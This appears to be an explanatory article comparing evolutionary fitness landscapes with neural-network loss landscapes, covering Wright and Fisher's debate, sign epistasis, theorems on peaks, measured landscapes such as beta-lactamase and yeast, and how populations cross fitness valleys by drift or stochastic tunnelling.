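# Fitness valleys in evolution and the loss landscapes of neural networks

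## What are a fitness landscape and a loss landscape?

A fitness landscape maps each possible genotype, the genetic make-up of an organism, to its fitness, the organism's expected success in leaving offspring. A loss landscape maps each possible setting of a neural network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, to the network's error on its training objective. Biologists use fitness landscapes to reason about what natural selection can produce, and machine-learning researchers use loss landscapes to reason about what training can produce. Natural selection and training both make improvements in small steps, so either could get stuck where no small step helps, even though much better genotypes or weights exist elsewhere.

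Evolutionary biologists have studied the problem of crossing fitness valleys for almost a century, mostly for mutations that are harmful individually but beneficial together. Comparing this problem with the one in network training takes some care, because genotypes and network weights form different kinds of spaces, and mutations move through them differently from training updates.

### Genotypes, peaks and accessible paths

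The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932. The modern formal version treats the space of genotypes as a graph. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (Krug and Oros, 2023) describes a genotype as a sequence of L positions, or loci, each of which holds one of *a* variants, or alleles. The value of *a* is 4 for DNA, which has four nucleotides, and 20 for proteins, which have 20 amino acids. Links in the graph join neighbouring genotypes, which differ at exactly one locus, so a single mutation turns one into the other. With two alleles per locus, the graph is a hypercube with 2^L corners and L links at each, which is a square for two loci and a cube for three.

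Wright put the number of possible gene combinations on the order of 10^1000, according to *A Shifting Terrain* (Dietrich and Skipper, 2012), a history of fitness landscapes. A thousand loci with ten alleles each would give that figure. Each genotype would then be one mutation away from 9,000 others and at most 1,000 mutations away from any other. The fitness of the genotypes in between is therefore a greater obstacle to getting from one genotype to another than the distance is.

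A peak is a genotype fitter than all its neighbours, and the global peak is the highest of these. An accessible path is a series of single mutations that each raise fitness. A fitness valley consists of the less fit genotypes that a population must pass through on a given route to a fitter genotype. Another route to the same genotype may have no valley.

Krug and Oros draw an example with three loci, each with alleles 0 and 1. The starting point is 000, the global peak is 111, and 100 is a lower peak. The three mutations can happen in six orders, so there are six direct paths from 000 to 111, four of which are accessible. The other two pass through 100 and are blocked there because the next genotypes, 110 and 101, are both less fit than 100. The genotype 110 is the floor of a valley for a population at 100, but it is fitter than 010, so a population at 010 can move up to it.

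A set of d mutations allows d! direct paths, where d! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to d. In *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) point out that all of these paths are accessible if no mutation changes from helpful to harmful with its genetic background. When mutations do change in this way, which biologists call sign epistasis, some or all of the paths become inaccessible. Krug and Oros mention a case from SARS-CoV-2, in which fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original Wuhan strain from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant. None of the roughly 1.3 trillion direct orders raises the protein's measured binding affinity at every step. This finding suggests how thoroughly interactions between mutations can block direct paths, but it does not prove that the virus had to cross a fitness valley, because affinity is only one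 component of a virus's fitness.

### One step of natural selection

Mutations arise at random with respect to their usefulness. Selection means that carriers of a helpful variant leave more offspring on average, and carriers of a harmful one leave fewer. But a new variant begins in a single individual, and in a finite population it often vanishes by chance even if it helps. Biologists call such random changes in a variant's frequency genetic drift.

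Theory is simplest when selection is strong and mutation is weak. Mutation is weak when new variants appear so rarely that each one either dies out or spreads through the whole population before the next arrives. This requires Nμ to be well below 1, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate per genome. Selection is strong when fitness differences outweigh drift, so harmful variants almost never spread. This requires |Ns| to be well above 1, where s is a variant's fitness effect. Under these conditions, nearly all individuals carry the same genotype most of the time, and the population moves over the graph as a single point.

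Srivastava and colleagues call the resulting motion an adaptive walk, in which the population moves to a fitter neighbour at each step. A random adaptive walk is equally likely to move to any of the fitter neighbours, while a greedy walk always moves to the fittest one. Both kinds of walk end at the first peak they reach.

The three-locus example shows how much the outcome of an adaptive walk depends on chance, even when the best genotype is accessible. Four accessible paths lead from 000 to the best genotype, but half of random adaptive walks from 000 end on the lower peak, 100. A third of all walks go directly to 100, and another sixth reach it by a detour such as 000, 010, 110, 100, in which the last step reverses the first mutation.

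Real populations don't always behave like a single point on the landscape. If mutations are frequent or the population is very large, several variants coexist, and harmful ones may persist long enough to affect how the population evolves. The single-point picture is still the right place to begin, because in it a population cannot cross a valley.

### Weights, gradients and three kinds of stationary point

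A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes a neuron that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A neuron with d inputs therefore has d + 1 adjustable numbers. In the common layered design, the outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. If biases are counted as weights, the n weights of a network define a point w in n-dimensional real space. Large networks have billions of weights.

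Training needs an objective. In supervised learning this comes from a sample of m inputs x_i, each paired with a desired output y_i. If the network with weights w turns x_i into Φ(x_i, w), a common choice of loss for a single numerical output is the mean squared error:

ℓ(w) = (1/m) Σ (Φ(x_i, w) − y_i)²

The gradient ∇ℓ(w) is the list of n slopes of this function, one for each weight. Gradient descent takes a step against it:

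w_new = w − η∇ℓ(w)

Here η is a small positive number called the learning rate. If η is small enough, each step lowers the loss by about η times the squared length of the gradient. The procedure is practical because an algorithm called backpropagation computes all n slopes together, in a small multiple of the time it takes to compute the loss once. Practitioners usually estimate the gradient from a small random batch of the data at each step, which makes the steps faster to compute but noisier. This variant is called stochastic gradient descent.

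Gradient descent takes no step where the gradient is zero. The shape of the loss surface near such a stationary point depends on the Hessian H, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives, whose entries measure how the slope in one weight changes as another weight changes. For a small displacement v from a stationary point, the loss changes by about ½vᵀHv. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the surface along n perpendicular directions. If all are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum. If some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle point, like the origin of x² − y², where the surface rises along x and falls along y. An eigenvalue of zero doesn't determine whether the loss rises or falls along its direction, so one has to look at higher derivatives. Gradient descent that starts exactly on a saddle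 point stays there, but from almost any nearby point it moves away along a direction in which the loss falls.

### How far the two pictures mirror each other

Selection moves a population uphill and training moves a network downhill, but the difference is only one of sign, since turning a loss landscape upside down makes its minima into peaks. In 1895 the French engineer and entomologist Armand Janet had already drawn an inverted picture of evolution, a surface on which selection acted like gravity and pulled species down into valleys. Dietrich and Skipper conclude that Wright arrived at his version independently. The difference in sign still makes the word "valley" confusing. A valley is the obstacle on a fitness landscape, but on a loss landscape it is where training is supposed to end, and the obstacle is the high ground between two valleys.

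Evolution and gradient descent take different kinds of steps, even if the loss landscape is turned upside down so that both go uphill. An adaptive step changes one locus and has to wait for a suitable mutation. If only one of a genotype's 9,000 neighbours is fitter, nothing directs mutation towards it. A gradient step changes every weight at once, each in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. A population has the advantage that its members can carry many different genotypes at the same time, whereas an ordinary training run holds a single setting of the weights.

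Whether evolution has a gradient depends on how the landscape is defined. The genotype graph has no slopes, only comparisons between neighbours. But Plutynski's *The Rise and Fall of the Adaptive Landscape?* explains that Wright used the landscape in two senses. Sometimes its height was the fitness of a gene combination, and sometimes it was the mean fitness of a whole population. In the second sense, the axes can be gene frequencies, which vary continuously. Wright could then write that selection changes the frequency q of a gene at a rate proportional to dW̄/dq, the slope of mean fitness W̄, which looks very much like gradient ascent.

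The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher rejected the equation as a general account of selection. According to Frank (2011), in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem*, Fisher objected that selection acts on individuals, not on the average condition of a species. He added that a quantity that selection can never reduce exists only in special cases. Later analyses showed he was right on this point, finding various conditions under which mean fitness falls. Treating evolution as gradient ascent is therefore a useful approximation, but it needs assumptions that gradient descent on a network does not.

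### Wright's peaks and Fisher's saddles

Wright first described his landscape to Fisher in a letter of 3 February 1931. He expected the surface to be "very humpy", because groups of mutations could be harmful individually but harmonious in combination. The next year, at a genetics congress in Ithaca, New York, he argued that selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, but that there would be "innumerable other peaks" that were higher and lay beyond valleys. He saw the problem of evolution as finding a mechanism by which a species "may continually find its way from lower to higher peaks". His solution relied on chance events in small, partly isolated populations.

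Fisher had already answered in a letter of 31 May 1931. Krug and Oros report that he conjectured that real peaks should be scarce, because a surface with very many dimensions has far more saddles than maxima or minima among its stationary points. A stationary point is a peak only if the surface curves downward in every direction. If each direction independently had an even chance of curving downward, about one stationary point in a thousand would be a peak in ten dimensions, and about one in 10^30 in a hundred dimensions. According to Dietrich and Skipper, Fisher thought a single peak with ridges along it was more likely than a hilly terrain, and on a single-peaked surface mutation and selection would be enough.

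In a letter that Plutynski quotes, Wright conceded that more dimensions make a continuously upward path from one point to another more likely. But he still maintained that there could be multiple peaks. In his reply of 5 June 1931, he cited the work of J. B. S. Haldane, another founder of mathematical population genetics, who had analysed the conditions for stable equilibria with two genes and held that more than one could exist.

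The weak step in Fisher's argument is inferring that there are few peaks because peaks are a small share of genotypes. In the most random landscape possible, which theorists call the House of Cards, each genotype's fitness is an independent random draw. With L loci and two alleles per locus, a genotype is a peak if it is fitter than all L of its neighbours. The chance of that is 1/(L + 1), since each of the L + 1 genotypes in the group is equally likely to be the fittest. The share of peaks shrinks as loci are added, but the expected number of peaks, 2^L/(L + 1), grows. It is about three for four loci and about 50,000 for twenty.

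Continuous surfaces can behave similarly. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* (2021) draws on theorems about certain random surfaces on which the average number of saddles grows exponentially with dimension. The paper takes these results to indicate many local maxima and many more saddles, and concludes that evolution would probably end on a local maximum rather than the global one. Fisher's premise and Wright's worry can therefore both be true of the same surface.

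None of this shows that Wright was right about living things. Related genotypes tend to have similar fitness, which the House of Cards model leaves out, and the number of peaks in a real landscape has to be measured. Researchers later applied Fisher's argument to neural networks, where they could compute the curvatures and check it.

Fisher and Wright also disagreed less than is often thought. Frank argues from Fisher's own writings that both men gave gene interactions a central role in evolution, and that the common textbook picture of Fisher as thinking that genes act independently comes mostly from Wright. Fisher and Wright differed over whether drift in small populations was necessary to shift a species from one favourable combination of genes to another. Fisher believed that year-to-year changes in selection could cause this shift in a large population.

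### Internal structure and reachability

Fitness landscapes and loss landscapes both assign one number to each point, without describing how an organism or a network produces it. Krug and Oros call the fitness landscape a conceptual shortcut because it leaves out how the body develops from the genes and how ecology affects how well that body does. The loss doesn't describe mechanism either, since two settings of the weights can have the same loss and compute their answers in different ways.

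Internal structure means the parts and mechanisms inside an organism or network, which this number does not describe. In organisms, examples include the lens of an eye and the binding site of an enzyme. In a network, the equivalent is a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A great many different genotypes or weight settings usually produce the same structure, so a search can build it without finding one exact point.

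A structure is reachable if the search arrives at it in realistic time. This requires more than an accessible path, as the walks that end on 100 show. Srivastava and colleagues define a genotype's reachability as the probability that an adaptive walk reaches it from specified starting conditions. They argue that the usual measures of a landscape's shape, such as its number of peaks, are not in general adequate indicators of reachability. Their definition sets no time limit. For a population, the limit depends on how many generations pass and how often the necessary mutations occur. For a network, it depends on how many training steps its developers can run.

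## When does epistasis create a fitness valley?

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. One form, sign epistasis, can close some or all of the direct paths to the best genotype. With two mutations, it closes both paths only if each mutation reverses the sign of the other's effect.

### A two-locus example

Suppose two loci have original alleles a and b, which can mutate to A and B, and that fitness is 1.00 for ab, 0.95 for both Ab and aB, and 1.10 for AB. The two mutations together would raise the fitness of a population at ab by 10 per cent, but either one alone would lower it by 5 per cent. An adaptive walk therefore cannot take either route from ab to AB, and both genotypes are peaks.

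In the table, the fitness of ab stays at 1.00 and that of AB at 1.10. If the fitness of Ab rises to 1.05, both steps of the route through Ab increase fitness, so ab is no longer a peak, although the route through aB still begins with a loss. If the fitness of aB also rises, to 1.02, both steps of each route increase fitness.

| Ab | aB | Effect of A without B / with B | Effect of B without A / with A | Open routes | Kind of epistasis |
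|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 / +0.15 | −0.05 / +0.15 | none | reciprocal sign |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | +0.05 / +0.15 | −0.05 / +0.05 | through Ab | simple sign |
| 1.05 | 1.02 | +0.05 / +0.08 | +0.02 / +0.05 | both | magnitude |

Magnitude epistasis changes the size of a mutation's effect but not its direction. In simple sign epistasis, one mutation reverses the direction of the other's effect, and in reciprocal sign epistasis, each reverses the other's. *Robust genetic codes enhance protein evolvability* tests for this by multiplying a mutation's effects on its two backgrounds. A negative product means the effect changes sign, and negative products for both mutations mean reciprocal sign epistasis. There is no epistasis if the fitnesses of ab and AB have the same sum as those of Ab and aB. In the last row, that would require AB to have a fitness of 1.07.

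Reciprocal sign epistasis also includes the opposite case, in which each mutation is beneficial alone but the two are harmful together. The single mutants are then the two fitness peaks, and the ancestor and the double mutant lie in the valley between them.

Simple sign epistasis appears to be more common than reciprocal sign epistasis. *Simple sign epistasis and evolutionary detours in fitness landscapes* (2026) reports that it occurs much more often in measured landscapes where epistasis is weak. Most theoretical models predict the same, with exceptions such as landscapes dominated by pairs of incompatible alleles. Many closed routes therefore have an open alternative.

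### From pairs of mutations to peaks

A two-locus landscape has two peaks if and only if it has reciprocal sign epistasis. If there are more loci, a third mutation may lead uphill from ab, so the number of peaks can't be determined from that pair of loci alone.

In 2011 Poelwijk and colleagues proved that a landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022), in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign Epistatic Interactions*, outline the argument for landscapes with two alleles per locus and no two equal fitnesses. They take the mutational path between two peaks whose lowest point is as high as possible, and call its least fit genotype v. The neighbours of v on the path, u₁ and u₂, are both fitter than v and differ from each other at two loci. One other genotype, y, is also a single mutation away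 from both. If y were fitter than v, going through y instead would raise the path's lowest point, which contradicts the choice of path. So y is less fit than v, both are less fit than u₁ and u₂, and the four genotypes form a square with reciprocal sign epistasis.

The three-locus landscape described earlier has such a square. Its peaks are 100 and 111, and the two genotypes between them, 110 and 101, are less fit than either. The second and third mutations therefore show reciprocal sign epistasis when the first mutation is present. Without the first mutation, they increase fitness in either order. The interaction between the two mutations thus depends on the genetic background, and the valley traps only populations that acquire the first mutation too early.

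Saona and colleagues then proved that n peaks require at least n − 1 instances of reciprocal sign epistasis, counting each such square as one instance. They used discrete Morse theory, which relates the shape of a structure to the critical points of functions on it, but a simple count gives the same result. If we link every genotype that is not a peak to its fittest neighbour, following the links always leads to a peak, so the genotypes form n clusters, one for each peak. We then link the two fitter corners of every reciprocal square. Extending the argument about v and y shows that these new links join all the clusters, and joining n clusters takes at least n − 1 links.

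A landscape can contain reciprocal sign epistasis and still have only one peak. For example, a third mutation, C, could open a path around the valley in the first row of the table. If C raises the fitness of ab from 1.00 to 1.02, and the fitnesses with C present are 1.05 for AbC, 1.04 for aBC and 1.12 for ABC, a population at ab can acquire C, then A, then B, and gain fitness at every step. A and B still show reciprocal sign epistasis when C is absent, but ABC is the only peak.

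Riehl, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrences of Reciprocal Sign Epistasis in Single- and Multi-Peaked Theoretical Fitness Landscapes*, showed that a landscape can have reciprocal sign epistasis in almost all of its squares and still have only one peak. They began with an "egg box" landscape, in which high and low genotypes alternate so that every square is reciprocal. They paired it with a single-peaked landscape on the same loci and added one locus whose mutation carries a population from the first landscape to the second. If that mutation is always beneficial, no genotype in the egg box is a peak, so the combined landscape has only one. Repeating the construction gives a single-peaked landscape on n loci in which 2ⁿ⁻³(n² − 5n + 8) − 1 of the 2ⁿ⁻³(n² − n) squares are reciprocal. That is one square in six for three loci, 64 per cent for ten and 96 per cent for a hundred, and the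 share approaches 100 per cent as loci are added.

An egg box with a universal exit is unlikely to occur in nature, but it shows that a landscape can have a large amount of reciprocal sign epistasis without having several peaks. Crona and colleagues proved in 2013 that a landscape has at least two peaks if it contains reciprocal sign epistasis and no simple sign epistasis. This condition is narrow, and according to Srivastava and colleagues, no sufficient condition for a general number of peaks is known. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima in fitness landscapes* (2026) reports that the share of reciprocal squares predicts a baseline number of peaks for unstructured landscapes. Landscapes with similar shares can still have substantially different numbers of peaks, because the arrangement of the interactions also matters.

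### Neutral mutations and the proof

The proof assumes that every mutation changes fitness. Ivankov and Zorin (2026), in *Sign epistasis can be absent in multi-peaked landscapes with neutral mutations*, showed that without this assumption a landscape can have several peaks and no reciprocal pair. For example, suppose that with three loci, genotype 000 has a fitness of 1.1, 111 has a fitness of 1.2, and the other six genotypes have a fitness of 1.0. Both 000 and 111 are peaks, but adding one other mutation changes a mutation's effect only from harmful to neutral or from neutral to helpful, never directly from harmful to helpful.

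A weaker statement about groups of mutations remains true. If the second and third mutations count as one unit, that unit and the first mutation are each harmful alone but beneficial together. Ivankov and Zorin call this "distant" reciprocal sign epistasis and prove that every landscape with several peaks contains it. The valley is wider than in the two-locus case because a neutral step separates the harmful mutation from the one that compensates for it.

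How much this matters depends on how strictly one defines neutrality. Saona and colleagues point out that their theorem holds even if the fitness differences are far smaller than experimental error. Krug and Oros note that even mutations that leave a protein's amino acids unchanged are not strictly neutral in experiments. The original theorem may therefore hold for real landscapes but be of little help in studying them, because the reciprocal pair it guarantees could involve differences too small to measure.

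### What small measured landscapes contain

To measure a landscape completely, researchers must build every combination of a chosen set of mutations, and each added mutation doubles the number of combinations. Srivastava and colleagues trace the recent surge of such experiments to a 2006 study by Weinreich and colleagues. That study examined a bacterial gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations separated a low-efficiency ancestral enzyme from a highly efficient one. The team built all 32 combinations in *E. coli* and measured the antibiotic resistance each gave. In 18 of the 120 possible orders, every mutation raised resistance.

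Sign epistasis blocked 85 per cent of the direct routes in this case, but the ancestor could still evolve along the others. The study is good evidence that interactions make evolution more predictable by limiting the orders in which mutations can accumulate. It is weaker evidence about how often valleys occur, because the five mutations came from a combination already known to work well.

A yeast experiment gives a clearer case of reciprocal sign epistasis. In *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations Causes a Rugged Fitness Landscape*, Kvitek and Sherlock (2011) studied an asexual population that had evolved for 448 generations with little glucose. They sequenced five adapted clones from different times. Three had separate mutations that cut short the gene *MTH1*, and the other two had extra copies of the neighbouring glucose-transporter genes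 *HXT6* and *HXT7*. Both changes increase the activity of glucose-transporter genes, and both had arisen repeatedly, but none of the five clones had both, and neither did any of the 46 others that the researchers checked.

Such a pattern might have been chance, so Kvitek and Sherlock built the double mutant and made it compete with other strains. Each change was beneficial alone, but together they made the yeast less fit than the ancestor. The single mutants are therefore two peaks in the two-locus landscape, and a lineage on one can reach the other only by reversing its first change or by passing through the double mutant.

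These need not be peaks when other genes can mutate. The researchers also tested other pairs of mutations, and a double mutant with the *MTH1* mutation and one in the gene *GPB2* was fitter than either single mutant. A yeast cell with the *MTH1* mutation could therefore still gain fitness, though not by acquiring extra transporter genes. None of the other tested pairs showed reciprocal sign epistasis. One showed simple sign epistasis, and three showed only diminishing returns, in which the second mutation helped less than it would have alone.

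No direct path to the fifteen Omicron BA.1 mutations increases binding affinity at every step, but this doesn't by itself show that the mutations interact strongly. Every direct path must include all fifteen, so a single mutation that lowered affinity on every background would block every path, even without epistasis.

### Three models of rugged landscapes

Small experiments cannot show what happens as the number of loci grows, so theorists study randomly generated landscapes. They mostly use three models, which differ in how similar related genotypes are in fitness.

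The House-of-Cards model assigns fitnesses independently at random, so it has no such resemblance. *Evolutionary Accessibility of Mutational Pathways* (Franke, Klözer and colleagues, 2011) considers direct paths to the best genotype from the one that differs from it at all L loci. There are L! such paths, each with L genotypes before the peak. The fitnesses of those L genotypes are equally likely to be in any order, and a path is accessible only if they rise at every step, which has probability 1/L!. The expected number of accessible direct paths is therefore exactly one for any L. But many landscapes have no accessible direct path, and a few have a large number.

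The NK model makes the amount of interaction adjustable. N is the number of loci, and K is the number of other loci that affect each one's contribution to fitness. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, give the fitness of a genotype g as

F(g) = (1/N) Σ fᵢ(gᵢ; gᵢ₁, …, gᵢK)

Here gᵢ is the allele at locus i, and gᵢ₁ to gᵢK are the alleles at its K partners. Each combination of these K + 1 alleles has its own random value of fᵢ. When K = 0, the loci act independently and the landscape has one peak. When K = N − 1, every locus affects every contribution, and the model becomes the House of Cards.

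In the Rough Mount Fuji model, fitness follows a steady slope with random variation added. A genotype's fitness is −cd + η, where d is the number of mutations between it and a reference genotype at the top of the slope, c is the steepness, and η is a separate random draw for each genotype. When c = 0, this is the House of Cards model again, and when c is large enough, the landscape has one peak. Krug and Oros report that for any c above zero, the chance of an accessible direct path up the whole slope approaches 1 as loci are added. This happens because the number of possible paths grows so fast.

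### How sparse interactions block long paths

Over long distances, the NK model with a small K is harder to cross than the House of Cards, even though it has far fewer peaks. Krug and Oros explain why with a version in which the loci form separate blocks of k = K + 1, each with its own small House-of-Cards landscape, and total fitness is the sum over blocks. A mutation changes only its own block's contribution, so a path to the best genotype rises at every step only if it rises at every step within each block. If each block has an accessible path with probability p, all L/k blocks have one with probability p^(L/k).

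In a block of two loci where AB is the best combination and evolution starts from ab, the block is closed only if ab is fitter than both Ab and aB. This happens in a third of cases, so p, the chance that a block is open, is 2/3. With 100 loci there are 50 blocks, and the chance that all are open is (2/3)⁵⁰, or less than two in a billion. In a House-of-Cards landscape with 100 loci, the chance of an accessible direct path is much higher, about (ln 100)/100, or nearly 5 per cent, even though that landscape has far more peaks: about 10²⁸ on average, compared with fewer than two million in the landscape of pairs.

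In the House of Cards, whether two mutations block each other depends on every other locus, so a step that is harmful on one background may be helpful on another. In the block model, the number of open paths is enormous when no pair is closed, because the steps in different blocks can occur in any order. But a single closed pair blocks every path, because no mutation outside the pair can open it. Krug and Oros report that most of the common ways of assigning partners in the NK model give the same result if K stays fixed as loci are added. The result also holds for indirect paths.

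A population in such a landscape can still make considerable progress. In the example with pairs, an adaptive walk would bring roughly two-thirds of the blocks to their best combination. Each of the others would stay at ab, the second best of its four combinations. But the population almost never reaches the genotype in which every block is at its best.

Real landscapes seem to lie between complete randomness and independent mutations. Franke and colleagues compared the models with data on the fungus *Aspergillus niger*, in which eight mutations, each harmful alone, give 256 possible combinations. They had fitness values for 186 and treated the other 70 as lethal. The average number of accessible paths rose with the number of mutations considered, which rules out the House of Cards model. The data fit both a Rough Mount Fuji model and an NK model in which each locus interacts with roughly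 half of the others.

In the same data, the number of peaks and open paths depended heavily on the choice of mutations. One set of four gave a single peak, with 9 of 24 direct paths open. Another gave three peaks and no open path, and a third gave four peaks and two open paths.

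## How can a single population cross a fitness valley?

When selection is strong and mutation is weak, a population behaves like a single point on the landscape that moves only uphill. In a small population, selection is weak relative to drift, so a harmful mutation can spread to every individual by chance. A second mutation can then complete the crossing. In a large population, harmful mutations almost never spread that far, but a rare carrier's line may still produce a beneficial double mutant before it dies out. Weissman, Desai and colleagues call the first route sequential fixation and the second stochastic tunnelling, and they derive how long each takes in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (2009).

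The two-locus valley described earlier can illustrate both routes. Relative to the ancestor ab, each single mutant, or intermediate, is less fit by s = 0.05, and the double mutant AB is fitter by b = 0.10. In this example, individuals reproduce asexually, and each mutation occurs with probability µ = 10⁻⁶ per individual per generation. The calculations below cover only the case in which A arises first. Including the case in which B arises first would roughly double the rate of crossing.

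### Fixation of a harmful mutation

A mutation is fixed when every individual carries it. The standard formula for the chance of fixation comes from the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation of N individuals is a random sample of the previous generation's offspring, with fitter parents contributing more on average. If individuals are haploid, meaning that they carry one copy of each gene, a single new mutant with cost s takes over with probability

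P = (e^(2s) − 1)/(e^(2Ns) − 1)

Servajean and Bitbol (2022), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, give this formula in an equivalent form and note that it strictly applies only to large populations and small fitness effects. A neutral mutation fixes with probability 1/N, because each individual is equally likely to be the ancestor of the whole later population.

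In a population of 100, a neutral mutation therefore has a 1 in 100 chance of fixation. For a mutation that reduces fitness by 5 per cent, the numerator is about 0.105 and the denominator about 22,000, so the chance is about 5 in a million.

The population size N is in the exponent, so the chance falls very fast as N grows. In a population of 10 it is about 6 per cent, not far below the neutral 10 per cent. In a population of 200 it is about 2 in 10 billion, and adding another 100 individuals divides it by 22,000. A larger population produces more new mutants, but only in proportion to its size, which is far too few to make up for the lower chance.

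Smaller reductions in fitness have much less effect on a mutation's chance of fixation. In a population of 100, a reduction of 0.1 per cent lowers that chance only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, because drift outweighs selection when Ns, the population size times the reduction in fitness, is well below 1.

Once A fixes, the population is at the valley floor and must wait for B. In a population of 100, the wait for B averages about 37,000 generations, which is short compared with the wait for A to fix. The population may also return to its original state, since a mutation that reverses A would raise fitness too.

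### Stochastic tunnelling

A population that tunnels goes from nearly all ab to nearly all AB while the single mutants stay rare. Population geneticists were analysing this kind of crossing in the 1980s, but the name comes from later research on cancer, in which a lineage of cells may need two mutations before it grows out of control. *Mutation-selection networks of cancer initiation* (2003) describes cell populations that are uniform most of the time, with occasional "stochastic tunnels" between uniform states. *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2004) analyses the case in which cells mutate from type 0 to type 1, and then to type 2.

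The rate of tunnelling is the supply of single mutants multiplied by the chance p that one of them leads to success:

rate = Nµ × p

Here success means that the mutant's lineage produces a double mutant whose descendants take over. Most double mutants' descendants do not take over, because even a beneficial lineage often dies out by chance while it is small. In the Wright–Fisher model, the lineage of a mutant with a small benefit b survives this stage with a probability of about 2b, or one in five in the example.

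To find p for a harmful intermediate, we can add up the opportunities for the second mutation. A lineage with cost s shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − s in each generation. Starting from one individual, its expected size is 1, then 1 − s, then (1 − s)², and so on, and the sum of this series is 1/s. With a cost of 5 per cent, a doomed lineage contains 20 individuals on average over its whole existence. Each has a chance µ of producing a double mutant, which succeeds with probability 2b, so

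p ≈ 2µb/s

In the example, p is about 4 in a million. This is close to the chance that A fixes in a population of 100, so the two routes are about equally likely at that size. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* gives a general formula for the population size at which tunnelling becomes the more likely route. For these numbers, that size is about 102.

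The formulas in Weissman and colleagues' paper give values of p half as large as those here because their model assumes more variation in the number of offspring than the Wright–Fisher model does, which makes drift stronger. When both mutations occur at the same rate, their results agree with Iwasa and colleagues' earlier results for slightly harmful intermediates and with Weinreich and Chao's 2005 results for strongly harmful ones.

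### Neutral intermediates and wider valleys

If the single mutant is neutral, the population has to cross a plateau instead of a valley. The average size of a lineage is then a poor guide, because most lineages die out within a few generations and a few become very large. Weissman and colleagues reason that a neutral lineage has a chance of roughly 1/T of surviving for T generations, and that if it does, it grows to about T individuals. It therefore offers about T² opportunities for the second mutation. A successful double mutant becomes likely once T² reaches about 1/(µb), so the chance that a lineage lasts long enough is about √(µb). An exact calculation for the Wright–Fisher model gives

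p ≈ 2√(µb)

In the example, this is about 6 in 10,000, or 160 times the chance for the harmful intermediate. One formula covers both cases and everything between them:

p ≈ −s + √(s² + 4µb)

The intermediate is effectively neutral for tunnelling when s is well below 2√(µb), which is about 0.0006 here. This condition doesn't depend on population size. In a population of a million, a mutation that reduces fitness by 0.01 per cent has almost no chance of fixing, because Ns is 100. But the reduction hardly affects tunnelling, because the second mutation usually arises before selection has had time to shrink the lineage.

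The difference between harmful and neutral intermediates becomes much larger in a wider valley. Suppose three mutations are necessary and both intermediates reduce fitness by 5 per cent. The extra step multiplies p by µ/s, which makes success 50,000 times less likely. If both intermediates are neutral, the extra step makes it only about 18 times less likely, because a neutral lineage that becomes large enough to produce one rare mutant often produces many.

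In a population of 100,000, the expected time to cross is about 2.5 million generations if the single intermediate is harmful and 18,000 if it is neutral. With two intermediates, it is about 125 billion generations if both are harmful and 320,000 if both are neutral. Wide valleys are therefore nearly impassable by this route, though populations can still cross wide plateaus. Neutral mutations can matter even more where many neutral genotypes form a connected network.

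### How crossing time depends on population size

The table gives approximate expected times for the two-mutation example, in generations. They leave out mutations that reverse A.

| Population size | Harmful intermediate (cost 5%) | Neutral intermediate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 1.1 billion | 1.1 million |
| 10,000 | 25 million | 160,000 |
| 100,000 | 2.5 million | 18,000 |

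When the intermediate is harmful, populations of a little over a hundred members cross most slowly. They are too large for drift to fix the harmful mutation easily and too small to produce many double mutants. A population of 10 crosses hundreds of times faster than one of 100, which suggests why dividing a species into small groups might help it cross valleys. When the intermediate is neutral, larger populations always cross faster.

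Once Nµ exceeds 1, new single mutants appear in nearly every generation. If they are harmful, their number settles near Nµ/s, where mutation adds them as fast as selection removes them. A population of 100 million would contain about 2,000 carriers of A at any time. These carriers would produce a double mutant about once every 500 generations. Since one in five double mutants succeeds, the crossing would take about 2,500 generations.

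Weissman and colleagues tested their formulas by simulating populations individual by individual, with 500 runs for each combination of settings. The results agreed closely with the theory, although near Nµ = 1 the predictions for neutral intermediates were accurate only to within about 30 per cent. However, how often real populations cross valleys depends on how many valleys of each depth and width surround them, and Weissman and colleagues stress that very little is known about this.

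### Competition with uphill mutations

A population that has not yet reached a peak may gain fitness from a single mutation before it crosses a valley. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* finds that populations of intermediate size are the most likely to do this, even if the mutation leads to a dead end. Smaller populations can cross the valley by fixing the harmful intermediate through drift, and larger ones can cross it by tunneling.

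As a population grows, it also behaves more like a greedy walk, up to a point. A small population usually has only one beneficial mutant at a time, so its next uphill step depends on chance. In a larger population, several beneficial lineages arise together and compete, and the fittest tends to win. If the population grows larger still, double mutants arise often enough to compete too, and a large gain from two mutations can beat a small gain from one.

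Tunnelling can compete with direct gains more easily than the mutation rate suggests. With the numbers used above, a mutant that gains 10 per cent immediately is only about 300 times more likely to succeed than a neutral mutant that needs a second mutation for the same gain, even though the second mutation has a probability of only 10⁻⁶. Pairs of mutations also far outnumber single ones, since a thousand possible mutations form nearly 500,000 pairs. Weissman and colleagues conclude that beneficial pairs could plausibly arise faster than beneficial single mutations, especially near a peak, where few single mutations help.

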